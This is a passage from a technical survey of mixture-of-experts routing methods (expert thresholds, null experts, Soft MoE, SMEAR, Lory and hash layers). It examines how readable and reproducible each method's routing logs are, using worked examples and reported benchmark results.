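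The table gives the loss on held-out text (lower is better) for a model with 575 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens. For the expert-choice models, the test used thresholds instead of the ranking.

| Routing in training | Tokens ranked together | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Token choice with a balancing penalty | none | 2.892 |
| Expert choice | 2,000 | 2.910 |
| Expert choice | 8,000 | 2.845 |
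| Expert choice | 64,000 | 2.841 |
| Expert choice | 512,000 | 2.843 |
| Expert Threshold | none | 2.844 |

Expert choice did worse than token choice when it chose from small groups of tokens, but with groups of 8,000 or more it did about as well as fixed thresholds. In a larger model with 2.4 billion parameters, Expert Threshold routing had a loss 0.067 lower than token choice, which Sun and colleagues equate to needing 1.6 times fewer training tokens. It also scored higher on CORE, a collection of language tasks, but CORE is a noisy measure here, since two versions of token choice with almost identical losses differed on it by two points. All these models are small by current standards.

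Of the methods for text, this one restores readability most directly. The thresholds are part of the model, like the balancing biases in DeepSeek-V4, so anyone with the model and a token's hidden state can work out which experts the token gets and how narrowly it missed the others. The table suggests that an existing expert-choice model can switch to thresholds without retraining if it ranked large groups in training. Training logs need more careful reading, because during training each expert must process between half and one and a half times its normal share, and a token can lose its place when an expert exceeds the upper limit. Sun and colleagues report that this rarely happened.

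Token choice can also vary the number of experts per token. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) adds null experts, which return zero without computing anything. The router gives all null experts the same score and picks the top k from real and null experts together, so a token gets only the real experts that outscore the null ones. With 64 of each, the balancing penalty pushes tokens towards filling half of their k places with real experts on average. The choice depends only on the token's own scores, so its routing entry is as readable on its own as in ordinary token choice.

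### Does the number of experts measure difficulty?

If harder or more important tokens got more experts, we could use a routing log to find the tokens that needed more computation. Tokens seem to differ in how many experts they need. When Wen and colleagues reduced OLMoE from eight experts per token to six or four, the probability it gave to the correct token barely changed for about 60 percent of tokens but changed greatly for about 10 percent.

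Zhou and colleagues counted the experts per token in a model with 64 experts and a capacity factor of 2. Most tokens had one or two, 23 percent had three or four, and about 3 percent had more. If every expert had picked its tokens at random, about 27 percent would have had three or four, and 5 percent would have had more. Zhou and colleagues take the spread as support for their hypothesis that the model learns to vary the number of experts per token, which could benefit important tokens, but it is no evidence that the extra experts went to the tokens that needed them.

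Their other experiment is more informative. It limited each token to two experts. Since the average was also two, the number of experts per token could hardly vary. Average accuracy on 11 language tasks fell from 84.0 to 83.2 percent, while a limit of three did no harm. Some variation therefore helps slightly, though we can't tell from this result which tokens benefit.

Many experts may also pick the same token because the router scored them about equally for it. Softmax makes each token's scores sum to 1, so a token can score fairly well with several experts only if no single expert dominates. In the example, two experts picked "rates", and its scores were the most evenly spread of the three. This explanation doesn't apply to the method of Sun and colleagues, which scores each expert separately.

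Their comparison of expert count with token difficulty gave mixed results. With expert choice over 2,000 tokens, harder tokens (those with higher model loss) got more experts. Over 8,000 tokens the relation was much flatter, and with fixed thresholds the number of experts peaked at medium loss and then fell. They call the relation "setup dependent". Position also mattered, with the first token of a text averaging about ten experts per layer under expert choice over 2,000 tokens but only about two with fixed thresholds. They describe punctuation as getting many experts in the main text but very few in the appendix.

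Raposo and colleagues found in preliminary results that tokens that go through more blocks tend to precede predictions with higher entropy, where the model is less certain what comes next. They also caution that the router must learn more than difficulty. Later tokens can't attend to a token in a block it skips, so the router may send an easy token through because later predictions depend on it.

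Wen and colleagues found a clearer link with entropy in 10,000 tokens written by a fine-tuned Qwen model. But in OLMoE's mathematics answers, the number of experts also rose steadily with position, which they interpret as the model saving its budget for later steps. If uncertainty also changes over the course of an answer, position may explain some of the apparent link with entropy.

Differences between kinds of input are easier to see. Kilian and colleagues trained models on images and text, with images supplying 74 percent of the tokens. Null experts reduced the image tokens' share of expert computation to as little as 36 percent, and the same image got different amounts of computation under different prompts. The amount does seem to follow what the task needs here, but more variation wasn't always better. Test scores peaked when about half the places went to null experts. When three quarters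 did, scores were lower than those of a model without null experts, even though the training loss kept improving.

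## Soft routing: mixing tokens or merging expert weights

Token choice and expert choice both make discrete decisions about which experts process which tokens. This makes routers awkward to train, because a slight change to a router's parameters usually changes no decision and so gives little training signal. Soft routing replaces the decision with an average. Cai and colleagues class two methods as soft routing. Soft MoE averages tokens, and parameter merging averages the experts' parameters. The routing weights can be recorded exactly in both methods, but a weight of 0.4 for an expert means something different in each.

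### How Soft MoE mixes tokens

In the Soft MoE layer of Puigcerver and colleagues, the router has one column of parameters for each slot, a slot being one input position of an expert. Multiplying the hidden state of token $i$ by the column for slot $j$ gives a raw number $L_{ij}$, called a logit. The layer uses this grid of logits twice:

$$D_{ij} = \frac{e^{L_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{L_{i'j}}}, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{e^{L_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{L_{ij'}}}.$$

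The dispatch weights $D$ sum to 1 down each column and the combine weights $C$ along each row. With one slot per expert, which tended to work best, expert $f_j$ receives the blend $\tilde{x}_j$ and token $i$ gets the output $y_i$:

$$\tilde{x}_j = \sum_i D_{ij}\, x_i, \qquad y_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\, f_j(\tilde{x}_j).$$

For "the bank rates", we use the logarithms of the nine affinity scores as the logits, so exponentiating them gives back the original scores. Dividing each column by its sum (1.30, 0.75 and 0.95) gives the dispatch weights. The rows already sum to 1, so each token's combine weights are its original scores.

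| Token | Share of E1's input | Share of E2's input | Share of E3's input | Weight on E1's output | Weight on E2's output | Weight on E3's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| "bank" | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| "rates" | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

E1 receives one vector, a mix of 0.38 "the", 0.46 "bank" and 0.15 "rates". All three tokens get some of E1's output back. The layer therefore doesn't assign individual tokens to individual experts.

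Unlike an ordinary feed-forward layer, this one also moves information between positions. If the experts passed on their inputs unchanged, the output for "the" would be a mix of 0.35 "the", 0.33 "bank" and 0.31 "rates". To know what the layer did to "the", a reader therefore also has to follow the other two words.

### How long the record is

An image model that cuts each picture into 196 patches and has 128 slots per layer produces 196 × 128 = 25,088 logits per layer. Recording token choice with k = 1 would take 196 numbers per layer. Puigcerver and colleagues usually replace the feed-forward networks in the second half of the model with soft-routing layers. In their small 12-layer model, that means six layers and 150,528 logits per image, which equals the number of colour values in the image itself (224 × 224 pixels with three values each).

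A reader can reconstruct both the dispatch and combine weights from one grid of logits, but not from the combine weights alone. The softmax that produces the combine weights removes the overall level of each token's row of logits, and the dispatch weights depend on that level. A log of combine weights therefore needs one extra number per token to recover it.

Giving each expert several slots makes the routing record longer but adds little information. Puigcerver and colleagues found that with 4 or 16 slots per expert, the parameters of an expert's slots pointed in nearly the same direction, so those slots held similar blends of tokens.

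The record would be shorter if a few weights in each column were close to 1 and the rest close to 0. Weights move toward those values when hidden states have more dimensions, but Puigcerver and colleagues found that this made training unstable, so they rescale the hidden states and the router's parameters to prevent it.

### What the weights look like in trained models

Puigcerver and colleagues examined a small model fine-tuned on ImageNet, using a batch of 256 images. In a few slots, the 20 to 25 heaviest patches supplied 90 percent of the weight, whereas a perfectly even slot would need 177 of the 196 patches. Other slots were far more even, so a short list of patches can summarise only some slots.

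Soft MoE drops no tokens, because every token has some weight in every slot, but some tokens contribute very little. Between 15 and 20 percent of the patches had a total weight of at most 0.25 over all slots, while 2 to 5 percent had more than 2. With 128 slots, the average would be about 0.65. A reader could treat the low-weight patches as nearly dropped, but would have to choose the cutoff.

The experts also differed in average combine weight, which scales how much of their output reaches the tokens. Depending on the layer, some experts had 3 to 14 times as much as others, though this doesn't necessarily mean they had a larger effect.

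Puigcerver and colleagues added up the weights in their largest model for all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. In one of the later layers, a few tens of tokens supplied 80 percent of a slot's weight on average. In the last two layers, each slot was close to a uniform average of all the tokens, so every expert received nearly the same input. The combine weights there were not uniform, and the researchers conclude that the experts weren't redundant. The experts must therefore have computed different things from nearly the same input, and the dispatch weights don't show how those computations differed.

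The images published with the paper look much more readable than this. For one photograph, they show eight slots in the first Soft MoE layer, with the patches shaded by weight, and different slots focus on different parts of the scene. Puigcerver and colleagues say they hand-picked these eight from 128 to highlight such differences. The images also show the patches in their original positions, whereas the expert receives them all added together in one vector.

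Adding tokens together can destroy information. Two patches with exactly opposite hidden states and equal weight in a slot cancel to zero, however large they are. In *Beyond Parameter Count*, Chung, Malik and colleagues (2024) proved that a layer with a single expert and a single slot can't approximate the overall size of its input (the square root of the sum of all the squared values), even to within 5 percent for large inputs. This holds however powerful the expert and the rest of the network are, as long as there is a limit on how steeply their outputs can change with their inputs. The theorem doesn't cover models that also pass the original tokens around the layer, as transformers do. It is still a reason for caution about the shaded pictures, because the expert may be unable to recover a patch from the blend even if that patch has a high weight in the slot.

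### Keeping only the largest weights

The obvious way to shorten the record is to keep only the largest weight in each column or row. In the example, keeping the largest weight in each column assigns "bank" to E1 and "rates" to E2 and E3, the same allocation that expert choice produced from these scores. Keeping the largest weight in each row assigns the three tokens to E1, E1 and E3, as token choice did. A Soft MoE log shortened this way looks like a record of expert-choice or token-choice routing, which the layer did not perform, and it omits more than half of what each expert received.

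We can work out how far a shortened log is from the truth. Suppose the tokens left out hold a share $\varepsilon$ of a slot's weight. If $a$ is the average of the tokens kept and $b$ the average of those left out, each weighted as in the slot, then the expert's real input is

$$\tilde{x} = (1-\varepsilon)\,a + \varepsilon\, b,$$

which differs from $a$ by $\varepsilon(b-a)$. With 90 percent of the weight in the log, the input is off by a tenth of the distance between the two averages. That may be harmless in a slot that concentrates on 25 patches showing one object. For a nearly uniform slot, a list of 25 patches would leave out most of the weight, and the ranking would depend on tiny differences. A shortened log should at least include $\varepsilon$ for each slot, so that a reader can tell the two cases apart.

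### What a weight depends on

Soft MoE's routing is much easier to reproduce than expert choice's. Soft MoE never mixes tokens from different inputs, so reproducing the routing record for one image or text requires only the model and that input, not the rest of the batch.

Near ties are also harmless in Soft MoE. If every logit in a layer moved by up to 0.014, the shift that switched experts in Zhu's experiment, each weight would change by at most about 3 percent of its value.

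A token's combine weights can be interpreted on their own, as in token choice, but explaining a dispatch weight requires the whole column, as in expert choice. If "closed", whose scores were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, replaces "rates" and the hidden states of "the" and "bank" stay the same, the combine weights of "the" and "bank" also stay the same, because each row depends only on its own token. Their dispatch weights all change, with the share of "bank" falling from 0.46 to 0.33 in E1's input and rising from 0.32 to 0.50 in E3's.

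A drawback of keeping each input separate is that every expert has to process a blend of tokens from each image, even if the image contains nothing that suits that expert. Puigcerver and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit "high-level specialization". It also means that a reader can't learn anything from an expert's presence in the log, since every expert is active for every image.

### How much the learned weights matter

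There is little reason to read the mixing weights unless they affect the results. Puigcerver and colleagues tested whether they do by replacing learned weights with fixed ones in a model with 256 patches, 256 experts and one slot per expert. In the "identity" version, the first patch goes to the first expert, the second to the second, and so on. In the "uniform" version, every slot is a plain average of all patches, and every patch gets an average of all outputs. Two other versions each learn only one of the two sets of weights. The table gives accuracy on JFT, the private Google image collection used for training, and on ImageNet after the model has seen ten labelled examples of each class.

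| Dispatch weights | Combine weights | JFT | ImageNet, 10 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | 54.3% | 74.8% |
| Learned | Uniform | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Uniform | Learned | 52.6% | 71.8% |
| Uniform | Uniform | 51.8% | 70.0% |
| Identity | Identity | 51.5% | 69.1% |
| Dense model | | 48.3% | 62.3% |

Learned mixing did best, scoring 4.8 points higher on ImageNet than uniform mixing. So learning the weights helps, and learning either set alone gives part of the benefit. But uniform mixing already scored 7.7 points higher than the dense model, which has far fewer parameters. More than half of the full 12.5-point improvement therefore came without routing that depended on the image.

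The identity version's routing record is about as readable as possible, since a patch's position determines its expert. But in this experiment, it scored 5.7 points lower on ImageNet than learned mixing.

People who choose an older method over Soft MoE to get more readable routing logs give up some quality, at least for images. In a comparison of small models with 256 experts, Soft MoE reached 73.7 percent on the same ImageNet test. Expert choice reached 69.7 percent when it ranked the patches of eight images together, and 67.7 percent when it ranked each image's patches separately.

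### Finding the experts that matter for an image

Specialisation is hard to define when every expert receives part of every token. Chung and colleagues propose a definition based on the model's predictions instead of its inputs. The experts are specialised if, for any given image, a small subset of them is enough to predict the correct label, and the subset can differ between images. Chung and colleagues test a subset by setting the outputs of all the other experts to zero.

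In their first experiment, they trained small networks with 4, 8 or 16 experts to recognise handwritten digits. The total number of expert parameters was the same each time, and each full network was about 97.5 percent accurate. For every test image, they tried every subset containing a quarter of the experts. At least one subset gave the correct label for 94.7 percent of images with 4 experts, 99.9 percent with 8, and 100 percent with 16. A random subset was right for only 47, 52 and 59 percent.

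These results are weaker evidence of specialisation than they look. The search uses the correct label and succeeds if any subset happens to produce it. There are 4 subsets with 4 experts, 28 with 8, and 1,820 with 16. If each of the 4 subsets were independently right 47 percent of the time, at least one would be right for about 92 percent of images, close to the 94.7 percent observed. With 28 or 1,820 subsets, the expected figure is practically 100 percent. The best subsets also beat the full network, which suggests that luck accounts for some of the successes.

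Their second method, which doesn't use the label, adds up each expert's combine weights over all the tokens in an image and keeps the experts with the highest totals. Chung and colleagues tested it on four image collections, with networks of up to 513 million parameters, and it did consistently better than choosing experts at random. With few experts, keeping only some of them could hurt accuracy badly, but with many experts the loss was often small. On handwritten digits, networks with 64 or more experts were nearly as accurate with half of them as with all of them.

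This helps in reading a Soft MoE log because it reduces 25,088 numbers to a short list of experts for each image and checks the list against the model's answer. It succeeds partly because leaving out the experts with the smallest weights removes the least from each sum. The list ranks experts for the whole image but doesn't show what any of them does, and each expert on it still receives a blend of all the patches.

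Chung and colleagues suggest running only the chosen experts to save time. In a model with eight large experts per layer, running only two reduced the time for one input from 21.5 to 10 milliseconds. The list of chosen experts would then be an exact record of which experts ran.

### Soft MoE for text

Like expert choice, Soft MoE is difficult to use for generating text, because each slot averages the whole input, including later tokens. Puigcerver and colleagues suggest hiding later tokens from the average, as self-attention does, but warn that this could tie experts to particular positions. They left the problem for future work.

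Researchers have since tried soft routing in language models. *SoftMoE* (2026) proposes a differentiable router for them and cites an earlier method, *Mixture of Tokens* (2024), whose subtitle describes "cross-example aggregation". Mixing tokens from different texts can avoid looking ahead to later tokens, but a text's allocation would again depend on the other texts in the batch, which removes Soft MoE's main advantage for a reader.

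### Merging the experts' parameters

Parameter merging leaves the tokens alone and averages the networks. Muqeeth, Liu and Raffel (2023), in *Soft Merging of Experts with Adaptive Routing*, call their version SMEAR. If expert $i$ has parameters $\theta_i$ and the router gives it weight $R_i$, the layer's output for a hidden state $u$ is

$$y = f\Big(u;\ \sum_i R_i\, \theta_i\Big).$$

All the experts have the same structure, so each parameter in one has a counterpart in the others. Suppose the router gives E1, E2 and E3 the weights 0.43, 0.25 and 0.32 for the whole phrase "the bank rates". If a parameter is 2 in E1, 1 in E2 and −1 in E3, its value in the merged network is 0.43 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.32 × (−1) = 0.79. The layer computes every parameter this way, then runs all three words through the merged network.

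SMEAR makes one routing decision for the whole input because merging the experts again for each token would take much more computation. Muqeeth and colleagues estimate that for an input of $L$ tokens and $N$ experts, running the merged network takes about $4L$ units of computation and building it takes $2N$. With 128 tokens and 8 experts, running it takes 512 units and building it takes 16. Building a new network for each token would increase the 16 units to 2,048, and the layer would need about five times as much computation in total.

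The routing record for each input is therefore short. Muqeeth and colleagues added small experts to two existing models and trained those experts. Their text model, T5, has 60 routing layers with 8 experts each, so the record contains 480 numbers per input, however long the text. Their image model has 8 routing layers with 6 experts each, or 48 numbers per picture.

But the model didn't run any of the experts in the record. It ran one network whose parameters are a weighted average of theirs, and that network may behave unlike E1, E2 or E3. The 0.43 is E1's weight in that average, not the share of the input E1 processed or the share of the output it supplied.

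### Three kinds of average

Averaging parameters gives the same result as averaging outputs when each expert is a single linear operation. Muqeeth and colleagues point out that this holds for some earlier methods that average convolutions, but not for their own experts, which are non-linear.

Averaging two experts' outputs can give a very different result from averaging their parameters. Let each expert compute $\max(0, au)$, with $a = 1$ in expert A and $a = -1$ in expert B. If each has a weight of one half, averaging the outputs gives $|u|/2$, which is positive for every input except zero. Averaging the parameters gives $a = 0$, so the merged network returns zero for every input. A log of the routing weights would record one half for each expert in both cases.

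Averaging an expert's inputs can also give a different result from averaging its outputs. If expert A receives the average of 1 and −1, its input and output are both 0. If it processed the two values separately, its outputs would average one half.

| Method | What the weights average | What runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Expert outputs | Every expert, on every token |
| Soft MoE | Tokens before the experts, outputs after them | Every expert, on its own blends |
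| SMEAR | Expert parameters | One merged network, on every token |

An ensemble is the easiest of these to read, since each expert's contribution to a token is its weight times its output, but running every expert is slow. Soft MoE's output is also a weighted sum, so a reader can separate the contributions of different experts to a token, but not the contributions of different tokens to what an expert computed. SMEAR merges the experts' parameters into one network, so no expert makes a separate contribution that can be measured. A reader can set an expert's routing weight to zero and see how the output changes, but the new output comes from a different merged network, and the effects of removing experts one at a time need not add up to the effect of removing them together.

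SMEAR did about as well as an ensemble on the text tasks and slightly worse on images. This doesn't show that the merged network computes anything like the ensemble's average, because Muqeeth and colleagues trained the two separately, and SMEAR's experts were only trained to work when merged.

In training, a SMEAR weight scales how much an expert learns from an input. By the chain rule, the gradient for expert $i$ is $R_i$ times the gradient for the merged network, so each input pushes all the experts in the same direction, in proportion to their weights. If the router usually gives nearly all the weight to one expert, the merged network is nearly that expert, and the log can be read much as in token choice. If the weights are more even, the experts may never have worked as networks on their own.

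### What SMEAR's router distinguishes

Muqeeth and colleagues looked for routing patterns by averaging the router's weights over all the examples in each dataset. They trained T5 on several language tasks from the GLUE collection. In one of the two T5 routers they show, most datasets have their own expert, but three that involve comparing pairs of sentences share experts. The other router sends most datasets to the same expert. The exceptions include a task with numerical answers and one with a distinct set of answer words, each with its own expert.

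The image model had to recognise the same 345 kinds of object in six styles, such as photographs, paintings and quick drawings. The two routers shown send quick drawings to two experts and route paintings and photographs alike. They spread clip art and sketches about evenly across the experts. Muqeeth and colleagues found less specialisation in this model than in T5.

They also trained routers that choose a single expert for the whole input, and found the routing patterns less meaningful. Several of these routers sent nearly everything to one expert, although in the image model they also sent quick drawings to a separate expert. In this comparison, parameter merging produced the weights that best matched human categories, even though its experts never run individually.

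These patterns show what kinds of input the router separates, but averages over a dataset can hide how it treats individual inputs. An even average could mean that every clip-art picture uses all six experts equally, or that each picture uses one expert and the choice varies between pictures. The main analysis also covers just four routers, selected from 68.

Some evidence suggests that the weights matter for accuracy. On the text tasks, SMEAR was 2.7 points more accurate than a hand-made rule that assigns experts by dataset. On images, it was 0.6 points more accurate than a rule that assigns them by style. It also beat a single expert with as many parameters as all of SMEAR's experts together, by 1.4 points on text and 1.2 points on images.

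### Merging experts for language models

SMEAR's router averages the hidden states of the whole input, which a model can't do while it is still writing the text. *CAMEx* (2025), a paper on another way of merging experts, describes this problem along with the cost of merging separately for each token. Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *Lory*, found a compromise that solves both. Lory divides a text into segments of 256 tokens and merges the experts once per segment. To avoid looking ahead, it computes the weights from the average hidden state of the segment before:

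$$\bar{h}_{k-1} = \frac{1}{256}\sum_{x \in S_{k-1}} h_x, \qquad e = \text{softmax}\big(R(\bar{h}_{k-1})\big), \qquad \bar{\theta} = \sum_i e_i\, \theta_i.$$

The merged network $\bar{\theta}$ then processes all the tokens in segment $S_k$. The first segment has nothing before it, so its merging weights come from its own average. In a model with 24 layers and 8 experts per layer, the routing record is 192 numbers per segment, less than one number per token.

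The weights recorded for a segment are computed from the text before it, which makes the record easy to misread. If a segment of Python code follows a segment from a novel, the log shows the novel's weights beside the code. When the model answers a question, Lory computes the weights once, from the prompt, and uses the same merged network for the whole answer, so two different answers to one prompt would have identical routing records. Computing new weights for each segment made little difference to the scores on the tasks that Zhong and colleagues tested.

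Zhong and colleagues averaged the routing weights over texts from books, Wikipedia, arXiv papers and Python code. The weights were similar for all four sources in the first layer but differed clearly in the middle and upper layers, where one middle-layer expert specialised in arXiv. The weights for arXiv and Python resembled each other more than those for books and Wikipedia, and Zhong and colleagues suggest this is because scientific papers contain LaTeX code. They contrast these results with earlier studies of routers that choose experts for each token, which found that those routers mostly responded to kinds of words.

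Some of this pattern follows from Lory's design. Averaging over 256 tokens removes most of the differences between individual words, so much of the information left for the router is about subject and format. Lory was also trained on data ordered so that similar documents followed each other. When documents are in random order, the previous segment is often a poor guide to the next, and Lory's advantage over a dense model was smaller. The gain was also smaller in a larger model trained without this ordering, though that model had only four experts.

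The readable domains didn't come at a clear cost in quality. The table compares perplexity (lower is better) for small models with eight experts.

| Model | arXiv | Books | Wikipedia | Web pages | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8.4 | 18.0 | 10.3 | 13.8 | 15.2 |
| Expert choice, by token | 7.5 | 17.0 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 13.6 |
| Expert choice, by segment | 7.9 | 17.6 | 10.5 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
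| Lory | 7.4 | 16.0 | 9.2 | 13.3 | 12.5 |

Lory did worse than token-level expert choice on web pages, the kind of text in the training data, but at least as well on everything else. Zhong and colleagues think specialised experts may explain Lory's lead on Python, but the paper includes no experiment that tests this by changing those experts' weights.

Many of Lory's experts may also contribute little to the merged expert. Zhong and colleagues count an expert as active when its weight is more than twice an even share, or above 6.25 percent in their largest model, which has 48 layers of 32 experts each. By the end of training, only about 900 of the 1,536 experts reached this level at least once in ten training steps, which cover some 40,000 segments.

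Zhong and colleagues mention that one could fine-tune a finished Lory model to use top-k routing, which would need less memory when serving many users, but they left this for future work. With top-k routing, the log would list experts that had actually run.

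## Hash routing: a fixed table from token to expert

The routers described so far work from hidden states, so nobody can know their allocations until the model has run. *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a fixed table that assigns every token in the vocabulary to an expert before training starts. This allocation is the easiest to predict in this comparison, but it adds no information to what is already in the text.

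### How the lookup works

In computing, a hash function is a rule that sorts many items into a fixed number of buckets. Here the items are tokens and each bucket is an expert. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $\bar{h}_t$ is its hidden state, the layer computes

$$y_t = f_{\text{hash}(x_t)}(\bar{h}_t).$$

The table assigns each token to an expert based on the token's identity, but the expert processes the hidden state, which includes context. Suppose the table sends "the" to E2, "bank" to E3 and "rates" to E1. "Bank" then goes to E3 whether the sentence is about a river or a lender. E3 can still process the two uses differently because their hidden states differ, but the log records E3 both times. If "closed" replaces "rates", the entries for "the" and "bank" stay the same, whereas under expert choice both changed.

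The layer needs no router matrix, affinity scores or balancing penalty. Roller and colleagues also suggest that a fixed table makes the experts easier to train, because a learned router keeps changing which tokens an expert receives while the expert is still learning to process them.

### Filling in the table

The simplest table assigns each token in the vocabulary to an expert at random. Because a few tokens make up much of any text, some experts process far more of it than others.

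A balanced table reduces this problem. Roller and colleagues count how often each token occurs in the training data, then go through the vocabulary from most to least frequent, putting each token in the bucket with the least text so far. The buckets are still not perfectly even, because some tokens each make up more than an even share of the text, which is about 1.6 percent with 64 experts.

If a token is common enough to exceed its bucket's share by itself, that bucket is never the emptiest and so never receives another token. Its expert processes only that one token, which makes the expert trivial to describe. The other buckets hold arbitrary collections of words.

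### What a reader gets from the log

Hash routing does better than any learned router on record and dependence. The log has one number per token and layer, and a reader doesn't need to store it, because the text and the table are enough to reproduce it. Neither other texts in the batch nor later words can affect an entry. The rounding errors that switched experts in Zhu's experiment can't either, because there are no scores to round.

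Further training doesn't change the table entries either. After fine-tuning on medical text, "bank" still goes to E3. Routing logs made before and after fine-tuning would be identical for the same text, even if everything E3 computes had changed, so comparing them would tell us nothing about what the model had learned.

The meaning test is harder to apply. A table with 8,008 tokens and 64 experts has about 125 tokens per expert, and a list of those tokens predicts the expert's inputs perfectly. But in a random table the tokens have no common theme, so no shorter description would predict them as well. The words "bank", "banks" and "Bank" may be three separate tokens, and would then probably go to three different experts. The list shows which words the expert processes but not what it does with them.

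Each expert probably affects the output a good deal, but the routing log does little to explain a particular answer. If a model handles "bank" incorrectly in one sentence and correctly in another, the log shows the same expert for the word in both.

### A code for almost every token

When several layers have tables, a token's record is a sequence of expert numbers, one per layer. One model that Roller and colleagues trained has five MoE layers, each with 16 experts and a different table. There are $16^5 = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences, or codes, for a vocabulary of 8,008 tokens.

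If the tables are random and independent, the chance that none of the other 8,007 tokens shares a given token's code is $(1 - 1/N)^{8007}$, where $N$ is the number of possible codes.

| Layers | Possible codes | Tokens with a code of their own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0% |
| 2 | 256 | 0% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 14% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 88% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 99% |

After five layers, only about 60 tokens would share a code with another token, so anyone with the tables could turn a log back into text almost perfectly. The log doesn't show how the model interpreted each word, only which word it was.

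The codes also affect quality. Perplexity on held-out text was 23.74 when all five layers used the same table, compared with 23.21 when they used different tables. With one shared table, words assigned to the same expert in one MoE layer share an expert in every other MoE layer too, so there are only 16 codes in total. Different tables give almost every word its own sequence of experts, even though it shares each expert with other words.

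### What happens when the table uses something else

Roller and colleagues tested many kinds of table to see which information is useful for routing. They trained the models on 1.5 billion examples to write Reddit comments, given the discussion so far. The dense model has 222 million parameters. In the other models, 64 experts replace the feed-forward network in the seventh of the 11 layers that generate the text. This raises the total to about 751 million parameters but keeps the computation per token roughly the same. Their main learned router is the Switch Transformer's, which uses token choice with k = 1 and a balancing penalty.

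| What decides the expert | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Hidden state, learned (Switch) | 23.65 |
| Current token, learned | 23.43 |
| Current token, random table | 23.22 |
| Current token, balanced table | 23.16 |
| Current token, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Current token, similar tokens apart | 23.17 |
| Previous token | 24.16 |
| Previous and current tokens | 24.19 |
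| Position in the text | 25.07 |
| Next token, as the dense model predicts it | 25.02 |
| Next token, the true one | 1.97 |

The paper reports one number per model and does not report how much results vary between training runs, so a gap of a few hundredths, such as the one between the random and balanced tables, is weak evidence of a real difference.

Routing by position is a sanity check. It adds over 500 million parameters but does no better than the dense model, so extra experts don't help unless the division of work follows the content. Images may be different, since Soft MoE's "identity" version also routes by position and clearly beat a dense model in tests by Puigcerver and colleagues. A patch's position in a photograph is probably more informative than a word's position in a comment.

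Routing by the previous token helps somewhat, but much less than routing by the current one. A table for pairs of tokens could have made routing more informative to a reader by sending "bank" in "river bank" and "bank" in "the bank" to different experts, but it did no better than the previous token alone. Roller and colleagues suggest that the previous token is less relevant and that there are too many pairs to learn from. A vocabulary of 8,008 tokens has about 64 million possible pairs, or a million per expert.

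The tables based on similarity matter most for legibility. Roller and colleagues built them by clustering the token vectors from a trained dense model with k-means, which groups nearby vectors. One table gives each cluster its own expert, the arrangement a person would find easiest to label. It scored 23.90, clearly worse than the random table. The other spreads each cluster's tokens evenly over all the experts and scored 23.17, about the same as the balanced table.

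They conclude that similar words may be the ones the model most needs to tell apart, which is easier if different experts process them. Uneven loads may also have contributed, because k-means doesn't make clusters equally large or equally frequent. But they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the random table was uneven too and did almost as well as the balanced one. In this experiment at least, the model did worse when its experts had themes, though the clustered table still beat the dense model by a full point.

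### Routing by the answer

The perplexity of 1.97 comes from a table that routes each token by the true next token, which the model is supposed to predict. Roller and colleagues call this table an oracle and use it to find out how much good routing could achieve. If the next word is "closed", the current token goes to the expert for "closed", which chooses among about 125 candidates instead of 8,008. The model's uncertainty drops from about 4.6 bits per token ($\log_2 24.90$) to about 1 bit.

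Choosing the expert by looking up the next word is an extreme form of the leak that makes expert choice awkward for text generation. The log of such a model would be very informative about the output, because the expert number narrows down the next word before the expert runs. But a model can't route this way while writing text, because it doesn't have the next word yet.

Roller and colleagues also tried using a dense model to predict the next word and then routing by that prediction. Perplexity was 25.02, slightly worse than the dense model's own. They attribute this to bias in the predictions. They also suspect that hidden states, which lean towards the model's predictions, may be a poor basis for routing.

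To test this suspicion, Roller and colleagues gave Switch's router a separate learned vector for each token in place of the hidden state. Perplexity fell from 23.65 to 23.43 with 64 experts and from 23.52 to 23.26 with 128. After training, this router always sends a given token to the same expert, so anyone could write it out as a table. Like hash routing, it depends only on the token, but its groups may be meaningful because they are learned. The paper reports only the router's perplexity, not which tokens it grouped together.

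### Where learned routing did better

The comparison between hash routing and Switch depends on the number of experts. These are the perplexities on the Reddit data with one MoE layer:

| Experts | Switch | Hash, balanced table |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24.00 | 24.01 |
| 32 | 23.79 | 23.58 |
| 64 | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| 128 | 23.52 | 22.89 |

The methods tie with 16 experts, and the advantage of hash routing grows as the number of experts increases. Roller and colleagues suggest that learning to route matters more when there are few experts, whereas with many experts, many ways of dividing tokens among them work well.

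Switch won in two other settings. One is the model with five MoE layers, where its perplexity was 23.00 and that of hash routing 23.21. This result used the better of two strengths for the balancing penalty, and with the weaker penalty Switch scored 23.19, practically a tie. The other is Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens and a very large vocabulary of 267,739. Switch scored 31.76 there, hash routing 32.32 and the dense model 33.09. When Roller and colleagues split the same articles into tokens from the 8,008-token vocabulary, hash routing was slightly ahead, at 11.58 against 11.67. (Perplexities for different vocabularies aren't comparable with each other.)

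They conclude that a table over a smaller vocabulary is easier to learn from. Vocabulary size can't be the only factor, because hash routing also won on a mixture of web text and books with a vocabulary of 51,200, scoring 26.99 against 27.41 for Switch. That model had 64 experts. In both settings where Switch won, each MoE layer had only 16, which fits the suggestion about few experts.

Switch also needs tuning. Without a balancing penalty, its perplexity was 24.80, hardly better than the dense model's. Roller and colleagues chose the penalty that worked best on the validation data, so they didn't put Switch at a disadvantage in this respect.

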